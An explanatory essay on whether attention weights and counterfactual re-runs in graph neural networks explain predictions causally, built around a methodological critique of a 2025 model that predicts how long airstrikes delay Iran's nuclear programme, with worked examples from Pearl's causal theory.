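# Attention weights and counterfactual re-runs as explanations of deep graph models, and what explanation claims in military AI can establish

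## What attention weights, intervention variables and re-runs are

Graph neural networks (GNNs) are machine-learning models for data made up of things and the connections between them, such as atoms and bonds, road junctions and roads, or power stations and cables. Engineers use them to predict traffic, screen drug candidates and forecast the weather. As with other deep networks, nobody can tell why a GNN gave a particular answer just by looking at the numbers inside it.

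The developers of some GNNs nevertheless call their models interpretable, for two reasons. The model attaches a learned number to each connection, which a reader can interpret as the strength of one thing's influence on another. A user can also re-run a case with one input changed, to ask what would have happened if we had done something else. *Strategic Counterfactual Modeling of Deep-Target Airstrike Systems via Intervention-Aware Spatio-Causal Graph Networks* (Meng, 2025) makes both claims for a model that predicts how long an air strike would delay a nuclear programme.

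### Message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Each node in a GNN starts with a state, a list of numbers that describes it, then repeatedly collects messages from its neighbours and updates that state. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) divides each round into three functions. The first forms a message from each neighbour, the second combines the messages regardless of their order, for example by taking their mean, and the third computes the node's new state from its old state and the combined message. All nodes share the same functions, so one trained model can run on graphs of different sizes.

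A simplified example has three nodes: a power plant P, a substation S and a factory F. Cables join P to S and S to F. Each node's state is a single number, 8 for the plant, 2 for the substation and 5 for the factory. Each node's new state is half its old state plus half the mean of its neighbours' old states. The substation's neighbours average 6.5, so its new state is 1 + 3.25 = 4.25. The plant's new state is 4 + 1 = 5, and the factory's is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5.

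After this round the factory's state still contains nothing from the plant, because no cable joins them. In the second round the factory's state becomes half of 3.5 plus half of 4.25, or 3.875, and part of the 4.25 came from the plant. In general, a node in a network with L rounds receives information from up to L steps away. According to Bahi, most successful models use only two to four rounds. In real models each state is a long list of numbers rather than a single number, and learned matrices replace the fixed halves. Training adjusts those matrices until the model's predictions fit its training data.

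### Attention weights

A plain mean treats all of a node's neighbours alike. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, let the model learn how much each neighbour should count. Their layer starts by computing a score for every neighbour j of a node i:

e_ij = LeakyReLU( a · [M h_i ‖ M h_j] )

Here h_i and h_j are the two nodes' states, M is a learned matrix that all nodes share, the sign ‖ places two lists end to end, and a is a learned list of numbers. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

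α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The sum runs over all the neighbours of i, and the node counts as a neighbour of itself. Finally the layer multiplies each neighbour's message by its weight and adds up the results, usually passing the total through one more nonlinear function σ:

h_i′ = σ( Σ_j α_ij M h_j )

The substation example uses M = 1 and a = (−1/3, 1/3), and omits σ. A neighbour's score is its state minus the substation's, divided by 3, which gives 2 for the plant, 1 for the factory and 0 for the substation itself. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The new state is 0.665 × 8 + 0.245 × 5 + 0.090 × 2, or about 6.7. A display of this model would show a thick line from the plant to the substation and a thinner one from the factory.

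Each weight is a share of a fixed total, so disconnecting the factory would raise the plant's weight from 0.665 to 0.88, even though the plant, the substation and the cable between them had not changed. An edge also has many weights, because every layer computes its own and most attention models run several copies of the mechanism ("heads") in parallel. Three layers with eight heads each give 24 weights for one edge in one direction.

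To show a single number per edge, one must therefore combine that edge's weights. The result is usually called an edge attribution, a score for how much one edge contributed to one prediction. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) works through a two-layer case in which one edge into the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The message from the first layer must still pass through the second, where the target node gives its own earlier state a weight of only 0.25. The first-layer weight therefore counts as 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and adding the second-layer weight of 0.25 gives an attribution of 0.475. A plain average of the two weights would be 0.575. Other attribution methods ignore attention weights and instead mask edges or trace gradients.

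Veličković and colleagues wrote cautiously that analysing attention weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability". Nine years later, Bahi calls the weights "a first, if unreliable, handle on interpretability".

### Intervention variables and re-runs

An intervention variable is an input that stands for a choice. In medicine, *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024) describes the simplest version, a model that takes the treatment as an input alongside the patient's characteristics and predicts the patient's outcome. Meng uses the drop time, the bomb configuration and the order of targets as intervention variables.

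Such an input makes a counterfactual re-run easy. The model predicts once with the choice switched on and once with it switched off, with everything else fixed, and the user reads the difference. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, write this difference as μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0), where μ is the trained model, x is everything known about the case, and the second input is the choice (1 for on, 0 for off).

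We can do this with the three-node example too. Let W be 1 if the operators keep the plant running and 0 if they shut it, and let the plant's starting state be 8 × W. The factory's state after two rounds of plain averaging is its predicted daily output in tonnes. With W = 1 the model gives 3.875, as before. With W = 0 the substation reaches only 2.25 in the first round and the factory ends at 2.875. So the model predicts that a shutdown would reduce the factory's output by one tonne a day.

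Künzel and colleagues point out that a model of this kind handles the treatment as just another input, and how much the model uses it depends on training. In one of their constructed examples, the treatment predicted the outcome so well that 97.5% of the model's decision trees split on it first. A model can also overlook the treatment, a limitation listed in *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026). A re-run of such a model gives a difference near zero, however large the real effect is. One remedy is to train a separate model for each treatment and subtract their predictions.

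A counterfactual *explanation* works in the opposite direction from a counterfactual re-run. The user names the output they wanted, and the method searches for the smallest change to the input that would produce it.

### Seeing and setting

Causal theory defines intervention more strictly, using notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) makes this distinction in nearly the same words.

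*Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. Suppose that 60% of all days are fine, and that 90% of days with a high needle are fine. Seeing a high needle then raises the probability of fine weather from 0.6 to 0.9, but pushing the needle up by hand leaves it at 0.6, because the needle doesn't affect the weather. In symbols, P(fine | needle = high) = 0.9 and P(fine | do(needle = high)) = 0.6.

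*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1995) gives the formal definition. It describes a system by a set of equations, one for each variable. The action do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the others unchanged. For the barometer, the replaced equation is the one that makes the needle follow the weather. The equation for the weather does not include the needle, so setting the needle does not change the weather.

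A model trained on a diary of needle readings and weather will output 0.9 when it is re-run with the needle input changed to "high". This is what the model computes for that input, but it is a wrong forecast of what would happen if someone moved the needle by hand. Whether do-notation is justified for a re-run depends on confounders, which are variables that influence both the choice and the outcome, and on identification, which is the proof that the available data can yield the causal quantity.

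### Four claims

When a developer says that a model "explains" an outcome, the statement can be about any of four things. Many models add a complication because they learn only from a simulator, not directly from the world. A surrogate model is a fast model trained to imitate a slower simulation. Suppose the model in the power example is a surrogate trained on the output of a detailed grid simulation.

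| Claim about | In the power example | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| the model | This model's prediction fell by one tonne because W changed, and the change travelled along the edges on display | Tests on the model: alter its inputs, edges or weights and record the output |
| the simulator | The grid simulation would also show a loss of one tonne | New runs of the simulation with the plant shut |
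| the world | The real factory would lose one tonne | A trial shutdown, or records of past shutdowns plus defensible assumptions about why they happened |
| the user | A manager who sees the explanation decides better about shutdowns | An experiment in which some managers see it, others do not, and the researchers know which decisions were right |

Any of these can differ from the others. For example, if the factory owns a diesel generator that the simulation leaves out, the model can match the simulator perfectly while both are wrong about the factory.

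Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that explaining a model can give a different result from explaining the data behind it. They trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then used two versions of a method called Shapley values to divide the credit for each prediction among the variables. The version that sets variables independently of each other gave body mass index no credit, because the model never used it. The version that accounts for correlations in the data gave it credit, because body mass index is correlated with the inputs the model used.

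Both versions are valid, and Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the question. A refused loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any particular model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the version that respects correlations recovered more of the 40 than the other did. That version still measures association, not causation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that most attribution methods become causal only under assumptions that are "rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied".

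A surrogate that fits a simulator well may not show which inputs drive the simulator. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, stress that several surrogates can be equally accurate and still give credit to different inputs. They suggest comparing explanations from different types of surrogate and checking selected cases on the simulator. Checking one re-run this way takes one simulator run, or a batch of them if the simulation involves chance. Computing Shapley values on the simulator would take thousands of runs per case, which is usually infeasible for the slow simulations that people build surrogates for.

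A simulation can also differ from the real system it models. Statisticians use the term structural discrepancy for the difference between the simulation's output at its best settings and what the real system does. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) says that people confuse the analysis of a simulation with the analysis of the physical system "most of the time". Large users of simulations treat assessing this difference as a separate task. For example, a US Department of Defense instruction in force since September 2024 sets out procedures for the verification, validation and accreditation of its simulations (DoD, 2024).

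In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) compare two models of Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades. The first is a straight line whose slope shows that each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 of a point more in mathematics. The second is a neural network that uses every recorded attribute of the pupils and cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. A high value of one of the network's weights may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. They conclude that a network can represent a phenomenon only as a whole, and that analysing it reveals only associations unless the analyst adds causal assumptions.

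### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers use the term faithfulness for claims about the model and plausibility for claims about the user. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two apart. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing and the judge wrongly takes it for the model's actual reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with any other sort of explanation.

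They also imagine a system whose unfaithful explanations help users. A model classifies texts and highlights words as the explanation for each answer. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. An experiment on users would correctly show that the system improves their decisions, but it would not be evidence that the explanations are faithful.

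Conversely, a faithful explanation can look absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a finding that one internal unit in an image-recognition network responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Most people would mistake an accurate account of that unit for a bug in the explanation software.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They think models that are supposedly interpretable by design, including attention models, should face the same tests as any others. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. The tests are hard to set up for graphs because, as Bahi notes, datasets other than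 artificial ones rarely have a known correct explanation to compare with.

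## A strike-assessment model that claims to explain causally

Meng finished the strike-assessment paper at the end of June 2025, about a week after the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The model is called IA-STGNN (Intervention-Aware Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network). Meng intends its predictions of delay for commanders comparing strike options and for diplomats who want to know how long they have to negotiate. Meng says that the model also explains why the delay occurs and is therefore transparent enough to inform national decisions.

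### How the model arrives at a number of days

The model has three inputs for each time step. G is a graph whose nodes stand for the attacking forces, the parts of the facility and the ground around it. X holds the attributes of each node, and W holds the attacker's choices. The output Y is the number of days until the nuclear programme resumes. Meng writes the relationship as

Y = f(G, do(W)) + ε

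where f is the trained network and ε is a random error that averages zero. The error term has to absorb everything the model cannot see, and Meng's list of such things includes hidden spare capacity in the facility and the course of diplomacy. Either could change a real delay by months.

Two physics programs simulate the damage, and a surrogate network learns to imitate them. The graph network then takes the surrogate's damage score as an input and predicts the delay. An explanation of the graph network therefore starts from another network's estimate and will not reveal an error in it.

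The simulations covered 112 configurations, with at least five runs of each. Meng compares IA-STGNN with four other models: ST-GNN, a graph network that follows changes over time; GCN-LSTM, which passes a graph network's output to a separate sequence model; and XGBoost and MLP, which use no graph. Meng gives the errors of the first two only as percentage differences, so the table converts them to days.

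| Model | Mean error | Accuracy on the most extreme 5% of delays | Variation in output when a choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA-STGNN | 4.17 days | 86.7% | ±12% |
| ST-GNN | about 4.8 days | 72.1% | ±23% |
| GCN-LSTM | about 5.3 days | 66.5% | ±28% |
| XGBoost and MLP | generally above 8 days | below 50% | no figure |

The advantage over ST-GNN is about 0.6 of a day. The summary figures don't quite match these results. The reduction in mean error is 12.8% in the abstract but 12.3% in the results chapter. The abstract also lists an 18.4% gain in accuracy on extreme delays, but accuracy rose from 72.1% to 86.7%, which is a gain of 14.6 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms.

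Meng does not say how the cases were split between training and testing. Repeated runs of one configuration differ by less than 3%, so if some were in the training set and others in the test set, a network could score well just by memorizing the configuration.

### Attention weights drawn as causal strengths

Meng's main explanatory figure is a map of the facility's components, joined by lines. The thickness of each line represents what Meng calls a causal attention weight, and these weights range from 0.00 to 0.40. Meng interprets a thick line as a strong causal influence and says the map gives military planners "a precise prioritisation reference".

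The weights are hard to compare across the map because each is a share of the total at the node that receives the message. If a node attends to itself and one neighbour, equal attention gives each a weight of 0.5, but with nine neighbours each gets 0.1. A line of 0.40 would thus be below average at the first node and four times the average at the second. Meng identifies one component as the source of most influence because thick lines run from it to several others, but those lines end at different nodes and are shares of different totals. The network also uses several attention heads and a sequence of graphs over time, and Meng does not say how all those weights were reduced to one number per line.

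Meng reports no test of whether the weights are faithful, such as removing the edges with the highest weights and measuring how much the predicted delay changes. Meng does find that the weights shift under different tactical choices, which shows that they respond to the input. But the predicted delay might still depend very little on the weights.

Meng's evidence is that the attention weights look sensible, with high weights on components an engineer would consider central and low weights on peripheral ones. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Meng built a similar ranking into the scoring. Meng describes a delay index as an objective for the model. This index is a weighted sum of recovery times, with weights that Meng set by hand from technical literature. The component with the largest hand-set weight is also the one the attention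 map shows as most influential. The network may have learned that component's importance independently, or it may have reproduced the weighting Meng supplied.

Training included an extra term, which Meng calls a causal path regulariser, to keep attention stable. The finished model's attention is therefore stable partly because of that term, and stable attention can still consistently favour the wrong path.

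### Choices written as do(W)

Meng describes the tactical inputs as do-operations in Pearl's sense. To carry one out, the software adds the tactical choice to the graph as a node, adjusts the edge weights and lets the attention redistribute. These changes all happen inside a trained network, so whether the new output predicts the result of actually making the choice depends on the network's training data.

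If the labels came from simulation alone, do(W) would be a fair way to write a claim about the simulator. The experimenter sets every input in a simulation, so there need be no confounders.

When planning a real strike, planners study the target first, and the properties that influence their choice of strike can also affect how long the target takes to rebuild. A network trained on such cases would need to adjust for this. *GST-UNet* (2025), which develops a causal method for data spread over space and time, notes that ordinary prediction networks for such data, including graph-based ones, make no causal adjustments and "thus cannot estimate counterfactuals". Writing "do" in the equation does not supply the adjustment. Meng also claims to trace the effect through intermediate stages, from damage to recovery to negotiation, which requires further assumptions.

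A more basic problem with the re-runs is that they should change only one input, but Meng's inputs overlap. The choice of munition appears in W and also in X, among the attributes of the attacking forces. Meng also says that imposing an intervention adds edges to the graph, so W changes G as well. If a user changes W alone, the network receives contradictory inputs. In the power-plant example, this would be like setting W to "shut down" while the plant's state still read 8.

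This overlap may explain why ST-GNN's output varies by 23% when a tactical choice changes, even though Meng describes it as a model without intervention inputs. The change presumably entered the model through X.

### Where the delay labels come from

This kind of network learns from labelled examples, so someone had to decide how long each simulated strike would have delayed the programme. Meng gives two accounts of how they decided.

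In one, the labels combine public estimates of the delay from the June 2025 strike. Meng cites three to six months from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, a repair time of 60 to 120 days from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and possibly more than a year from Israel's atomic energy commission. A weighted average of these produced a range of 45 to 365 days. The bottom of that range is lower than any of the three estimates, and Meng doesn't explain why.

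In the other account, the labels are recovery times from the simulation, which experts then corrected.

These accounts have very different consequences for the re-runs. All three agency estimates concern the same strike, so they don't show how the delay would have differed under another option. Whatever the network learned about differences between options must have come from the simulation or the experts. If the experts raised the labels of options they considered effective, the network learned their opinion, and a re-run would present that opinion as the effect of the choice.

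The mean error of 4.17 days measures how closely the network reproduces the labels. Meng puts the labels' standard deviation below 3.4%, which is about four days on a label of 120 days, so the fit is good. But the agencies whose estimates went into the labels disagree by months. The middle of the US range is about 135 days, at least 230 days short of the longer Israeli estimate, and that gap is more than 50 times the reported error.

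A caption elsewhere in the paper illustrates the confusion of scales by giving 3.5 days as the delay above which the diplomatic window should be adjusted. Every label in the 45-to-365-day range exceeds that threshold, and so does the model's average error.

Meng also appeals repeatedly to IAEA field data, including a damage investigation at one of the sites, but the IAEA had no inspectors there. The Irish Times (2025) reported on 23 June that inspections had been impossible since 13 June, before the US strike. It quoted the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that nobody could yet have fully assessed the underground damage. Iran Watch's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025) reproduces the press release that Meng cites, in which Grossi asks for verification work to resume. In its account of the damage, the IAEA said it was following events through information from Iran's nuclear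 regulator. Meng nevertheless presents one of the model's re-runs as agreeing with an "IAEA Field Recovery Assessment".

### A loss that rewards predicting no effect

Training minimises a number called the loss, and Meng's loss has three parts. One is the squared error between predicted and labelled delays, and another is the attention regulariser. The remaining part, the "counterfactual consistency" loss, takes a case i, swaps its choices for those of another case j, and squares the difference between the two predictions:

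L = Σ ( f(G_i, X_i, W_i) − f(G_i, X_i, W_j) )²

The sum runs over pairs of cases, and a constant λ sets the weight of this term. Meng says it penalises inconsistent responses and makes strategies comparable, but the term is smallest, at zero, when the prediction stays the same whatever the attacker chooses. It contains no label, so it penalises a correct difference between two options as heavily as a false one.

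A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that two options for the same target have labels of 100 and 200 days, and that the network is flexible enough to give them any two predictions, p and q. If we count the pair once and leave out the attention term, training minimises

(p − 100)² + (q − 200)² + λ(p − q)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives p + q = 300 and q − p = 100/(1 + 2λ). The average of the two predictions is right, but the gap between them shrinks as λ grows.

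| λ | First option | Second option | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | 200 days | 100 days |
| 0.5 | 125 days | 175 days | 50 days |
| 1 | 133 days | 167 days | 33 days |
| 5 | 145 days | 155 days | 9 days |

At λ = 1, a commander who asks what difference the second option makes gets an answer of 33 days, although the difference in the training data is 100 days. Meng does not report the value of λ. The shrinkage might be stronger than in the table, because Meng's formula averages the squared errors but sums the consistency penalties. With two cases, that changes the gap to 100/(1 + 4λ), or 20 days at λ = 1.

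Now suppose only the first option has a label. The term (q − 200)² disappears, and the loss is smallest when p and q are both 100. The predicted gap is then zero for any positive λ, however different the two options really are. A re-run would be most useful in this situation, because nobody has simulated the alternative. In a real network, other labelled cases would also influence q, since all cases share the same parameters, but the consistency term would still pull q towards p.

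A model that takes the choice as one more input may already make little use of it, and Meng's loss is designed to push the model to use it even less.

Meng describes the pairs as having the same operational structure but different tactics, and does not limit the penalty to choices known to make no difference. With that limit, the penalty would be sensible. It would be like training an image classifier to give the same answer for a bright and a dark photograph of a cat, which is reasonable because brightness does not change the animal.

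A better defence is that shrinkage can reduce error when data are noisy, which is why statisticians often use it. Suppose that the true gap between two options is 20 days, but noise in the labels gives the observed gap a root-mean-square error of 40 days. A model that reproduces the observed gap has the same 40-day error. A model that cuts every observed gap to a third, as the loss does at λ = 1, has an error of about 19 days. It underestimates the effect, but it removes most of the noise.

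The same shrinkage increases the error when the true gap is large. If the true gap is 100 days and the noise is unchanged, the error rises from 40 days to 68. The right amount of shrinkage therefore depends on how noisy the labels are, and Meng reports that they are very precise, with a standard deviation of 3.4%. If the errors are independent, the gap between labels of 100 and 200 days has a noise of about 7.6 days. At that noise level, cutting the measured gap to a third helps only if the true gap is less than about 11 days. Strong shrinkage is therefore a mistake unless the labels are much noisier than Meng reports.

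### Why low variation is no sign of accuracy

Meng treats the figures of 12%, 23% and 28% as evidence that IA-STGNN gives more reliable counterfactual answers than the models it is compared with. But a model that predicted 150 days for every strike would score 0%, which is better than all three. Since the loss penalises variation, training should also produce a low figure whether or not the predictions are good.

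The figures can't be interpreted without knowing how much the simulated delay changed under the same substitutions. IA-STGNN did well if that change was 12%, but GCN-LSTM came closest if it was 28%. Meng says that simulations of the alternative strikes exist, so a comparison of predicted and simulated changes should have been possible, but the paper doesn't give one for the models.

Meng's own example is also hard to reconcile with the headline figure, which puts variation under substitution within 12%. One substitution lowered the model's normalised delay from 0.82 to 0.57, a drop of 30%. Meng presents this large drop as a success because it fits expectations about that substitution. Fitting expectations is a better standard than low variation, but a different one.

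Meng's plan includes a comparison with an attention model that lacks the counterfactual component. This comparison could have isolated the component's effect, but the results chapter has no figures for the attention model.

### The standards the paper cites

Meng supports nearly every claim about data quality by citing publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly SP 800-160 and SP 800-207. According to Meng, these publications require repeatable simulations, traceable explanations and consistent models.

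SP 800-207 is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which defines an approach to network security and describes where it could improve an organisation's IT security. Meng's reference list includes it under its real title, and then gives the same number to a "Technical Guide for Modeling and Simulation Quality".

SP 800-160 is a guide to systems security engineering, as its title in Meng's reference list shows. Meng cites it for a rule that repeated simulations should vary by less than 3%, and for a repeatability audit in which the labels achieved over 95% conformance. The paper also makes compliance with SP 800-160 the condition for putting the model into a military chain of command, where Meng would like it to help generate orders. But a system could follow good security practice and still predict delays badly.

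Repeatability would be weak evidence even if it had come from the right standard, because a simulation that omits part of the real system omits it on every run, and the results may still agree with one another to within 3%.

### Limits that Meng concedes

Meng acknowledges serious problems with the data. The layout of a strategic target is secret, so modellers have to reconstruct it by analogy. The delay labels mix several kinds of time, such as the time until a function returns and the time until the whole system is stable, and nobody can read them directly from observations. Producing the labels requires senior experts, which makes the method hard to repeat elsewhere. The number of combinations of choices also grows exponentially, so a network trained on too few of them may overfit to familiar patterns of attack.

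Meng calls these limits a fundamental challenge to the credibility of strategic AI, yet concludes the same paper by describing the data as high quality and the model as ready to extend to other targets. Meng also acknowledges limits only in the data, and does not question whether attention weights measure causal strength or whether the consistency loss suppresses real effects.

### Whether anyone could still observe the real delay

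The June 2025 strike was the only real event behind the model. The actual delay to the programme would have provided at least one check on a prediction, but measuring it requires knowing when the programme resumed.

US officials gave conflicting accounts. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) quotes Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, as saying in March 2026 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that this version came from her written testimony, and that at the hearing she said Iran was "trying to recover" from severe damage. Roll Call (2026) also noted the contradiction and mentioned earlier press reports of intelligence assessments that found the damage was less than total.

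The IAEA could not settle the matter. In June 2026, the agency could not say whether Iran had suspended enrichment or where its enriched uranium was (Dawn, *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*, 2026). It still had no access to the bombed sites in November, when four Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors had also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared just before the 2025 bombing, and the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or status (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

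By then a second campaign could also have affected the delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that this war also hit nuclear facilities. Any delay after that date may be due to either campaign. Statisticians call such an observation censored. At most, one could learn whether the first delay had already ended when the second campaign began, about 250 days after the US strike.

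If Gabbard's written testimony is right, the delay had not ended and had already outlasted the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of three to six months. If her spoken version is right, recovery had begun at some unknown earlier date. Secret intelligence might narrow this down, but it would not show when the delay would have ended without the second campaign. Even if the written version is right, the cause of the delay is uncertain, because a government may postpone rebuilding for fear of another attack. Meng's Y would count those months as an effect of the first strike's damage.

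## What causal theory requires before a re-run counts as a counterfactual

A re-run is about a strike that did not take place, so no record could contain its outcome, not even an exact record of the real delay. Working out that outcome requires some knowledge of causes as well as data, and causal theory is largely about how much of that knowledge is enough.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. Association questions are about what to expect after seeing something. Intervention questions are about what would happen if somebody did something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, in a case whose outcome we already know.

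*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) compares the three levels using an invented disease. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to it. Every resistant patient who takes a certain drug survives, and everyone else who takes it dies. The records don't show who is resistant, but doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

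| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without it and died, what share would have lived if they had taken it? | about 2% |

A model trained on these records would predict a survival rate 42 percentage points higher with the drug than without it. Yet fewer people would survive if everyone got the drug than if nobody did. The predicted difference reflects how well the doctors chose which patients to treat, rather than the effect of the drug itself.

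In Pearl's terms, most counterfactual re-runs answer an intervention question at best. A re-run returns a typical outcome for cases with the changed inputs, whereas a counterfactual question also takes into account the outcome that the case actually had.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a system by a structural causal model, which combines equations like those of Galles and Pearl with probabilities for the background factors that the equations don't explain. Anyone who knew the whole model could answer questions at all three levels. Usually people have only data that the system produced, and the causal hierarchy theorem limits what they can infer from it. For almost every system, there is another that produces the same data at one level but has a different answer to some question at a higher level. Here "almost every" means that a system drawn at random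 from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

The theorem applies to experiments too. Suppose a perfect randomised trial finds that half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or half the patients may survive only with it and the other half only without it. The trial would give the same results in both cases, however large it was. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, and would have lived without it in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this difference matters when deciding who or what is to blame.

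Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but it needs assumptions in addition to data. Ibeling and Icard (2021) use different mathematics in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* to reach a similar conclusion, that causal inference without substantive assumptions works only in a "meager" set of systems. An effect is identifiable if it has the same value in every system that fits both the data and the assumptions.

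A correct causal diagram may not be enough to identify an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two systems with the same diagram and observational data, in which an unrecorded factor influences both X and Y. Setting X to 1 produces Y with probability 5/8 in one system and 1/4 in the other.

### Repair crews that seem to cause delays

A power company has a limited number of repair crews and sends them mostly to badly damaged stations. Severe damage takes 10 days to repair without a crew and 6 with one, and light damage takes 4 days without a crew and 2 with one. Half of the stations have severe damage. Of these, 90% get a crew, compared with 10% of the lightly damaged ones. The company records whether a crew went and how long the outage lasted, but not the damage. Out of 100 stations, we would have:

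| | With a crew | Without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Severe damage | 45 stations, 6 days each | 5 stations, 10 days each |
| Light damage | 5 stations, 2 days each | 45 stations, 4 days each |
| Average outage | 5.6 days | 4.6 days |

A perfect predictor trained on the company's records would give an outage of 5.6 days with a crew and 4.6 without. Re-running a case with the crew switched on therefore raises the predicted outage by 1.0 day. But outages would average 4 days if the company sent a crew to every station and 7 if it sent none, so crews actually shorten outages by 3 days on average.

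More data would not help, because the predictor already matches the records perfectly. The trouble is that other worlds would have produced the same records:

| How the records could have come about | Average effect of a crew |
|---|---|
| Dispatchers sent crews mostly to badly damaged stations, as above | saves 3 days |
| Every outage would have lasted just as long either way, and crews happened to go to the 6-day and 2-day stations | none |
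| Dispatchers tossed a coin for each station | adds 1 day |

The world in the middle row is contrived but consistent with the records. We reject it because of what we know about dispatchers and repairs.

Zhao and Hastie's *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019) recounts a real case with the same structure. Caruana and colleagues trained a model on hospital data, and it learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without. The asthmatics did better because the hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide which patients could safely go home would have put the asthmatics at risk.

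The repair example also shows how a counterfactual differs from an average effect. Suppose a station had no crew and was out for 10 days. Only severe damage takes that long, so with a crew the outage would have lasted 6 days, a saving of 4 days rather than the average 3. We can work this out because we can infer the damage from the outcome and we know how long each type of damage takes to repair. If the company had recorded the damage, then damage and crew together would determine the outage exactly, and the intervention and counterfactual questions would have the same answer. In real data something usually remains unexplained, and then the answers can differ.

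### What neural networks and graphs add

Even a neural network large enough to approximate practically any function can't be relied on to learn the true causal model from observational data. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show why in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They define a neural causal model, in which a separate small network computes each variable from its causes and from random noise. They prove that for any structural causal model there is a neural one that agrees with it at all three levels, but that the hierarchy theorem still applies. Many neural models fit the same observational data but predict different effects of interventions, and training on that data can produce any of them, whether or not its predictions are correct.

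Their remedy is to restrict the network to models consistent with a given causal diagram, which has to come from somewhere other than the observational data. Their algorithm then determines whether the diagram and the data identify the effect and, if they do, estimates it.

*Relating Graph Neural Networks to Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) extends this work to GNNs. It defines an intervention on a node as removing the messages the node receives from its causes, which matches Pearl's replacement of an equation. An ordinary re-run leaves those messages in place. In the earlier three-node example, shutting the power plant set its starting state to 0, but the substation's message still reached it and brought its state back up to 1 after the first round. This made no difference to the factory after two rounds, but in a third round the factory would have received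 some of the power of a plant that was supposed to be shut. Adding edges, as Meng's software does, also differs from cutting the incoming messages.

Zečević and colleagues prove that a GNN can in principle reproduce the equations of any structural causal model. They say such a GNN would be hard to train, because a GNN applies the same functions at every node while each variable in a causal model has its own mechanism. They therefore build a more practical graph model, which can represent some answers to interventional questions about any system but cannot answer counterfactual ones. This model can identify an effect only if the effect is already identifiable from the true causal graph and the observational data.

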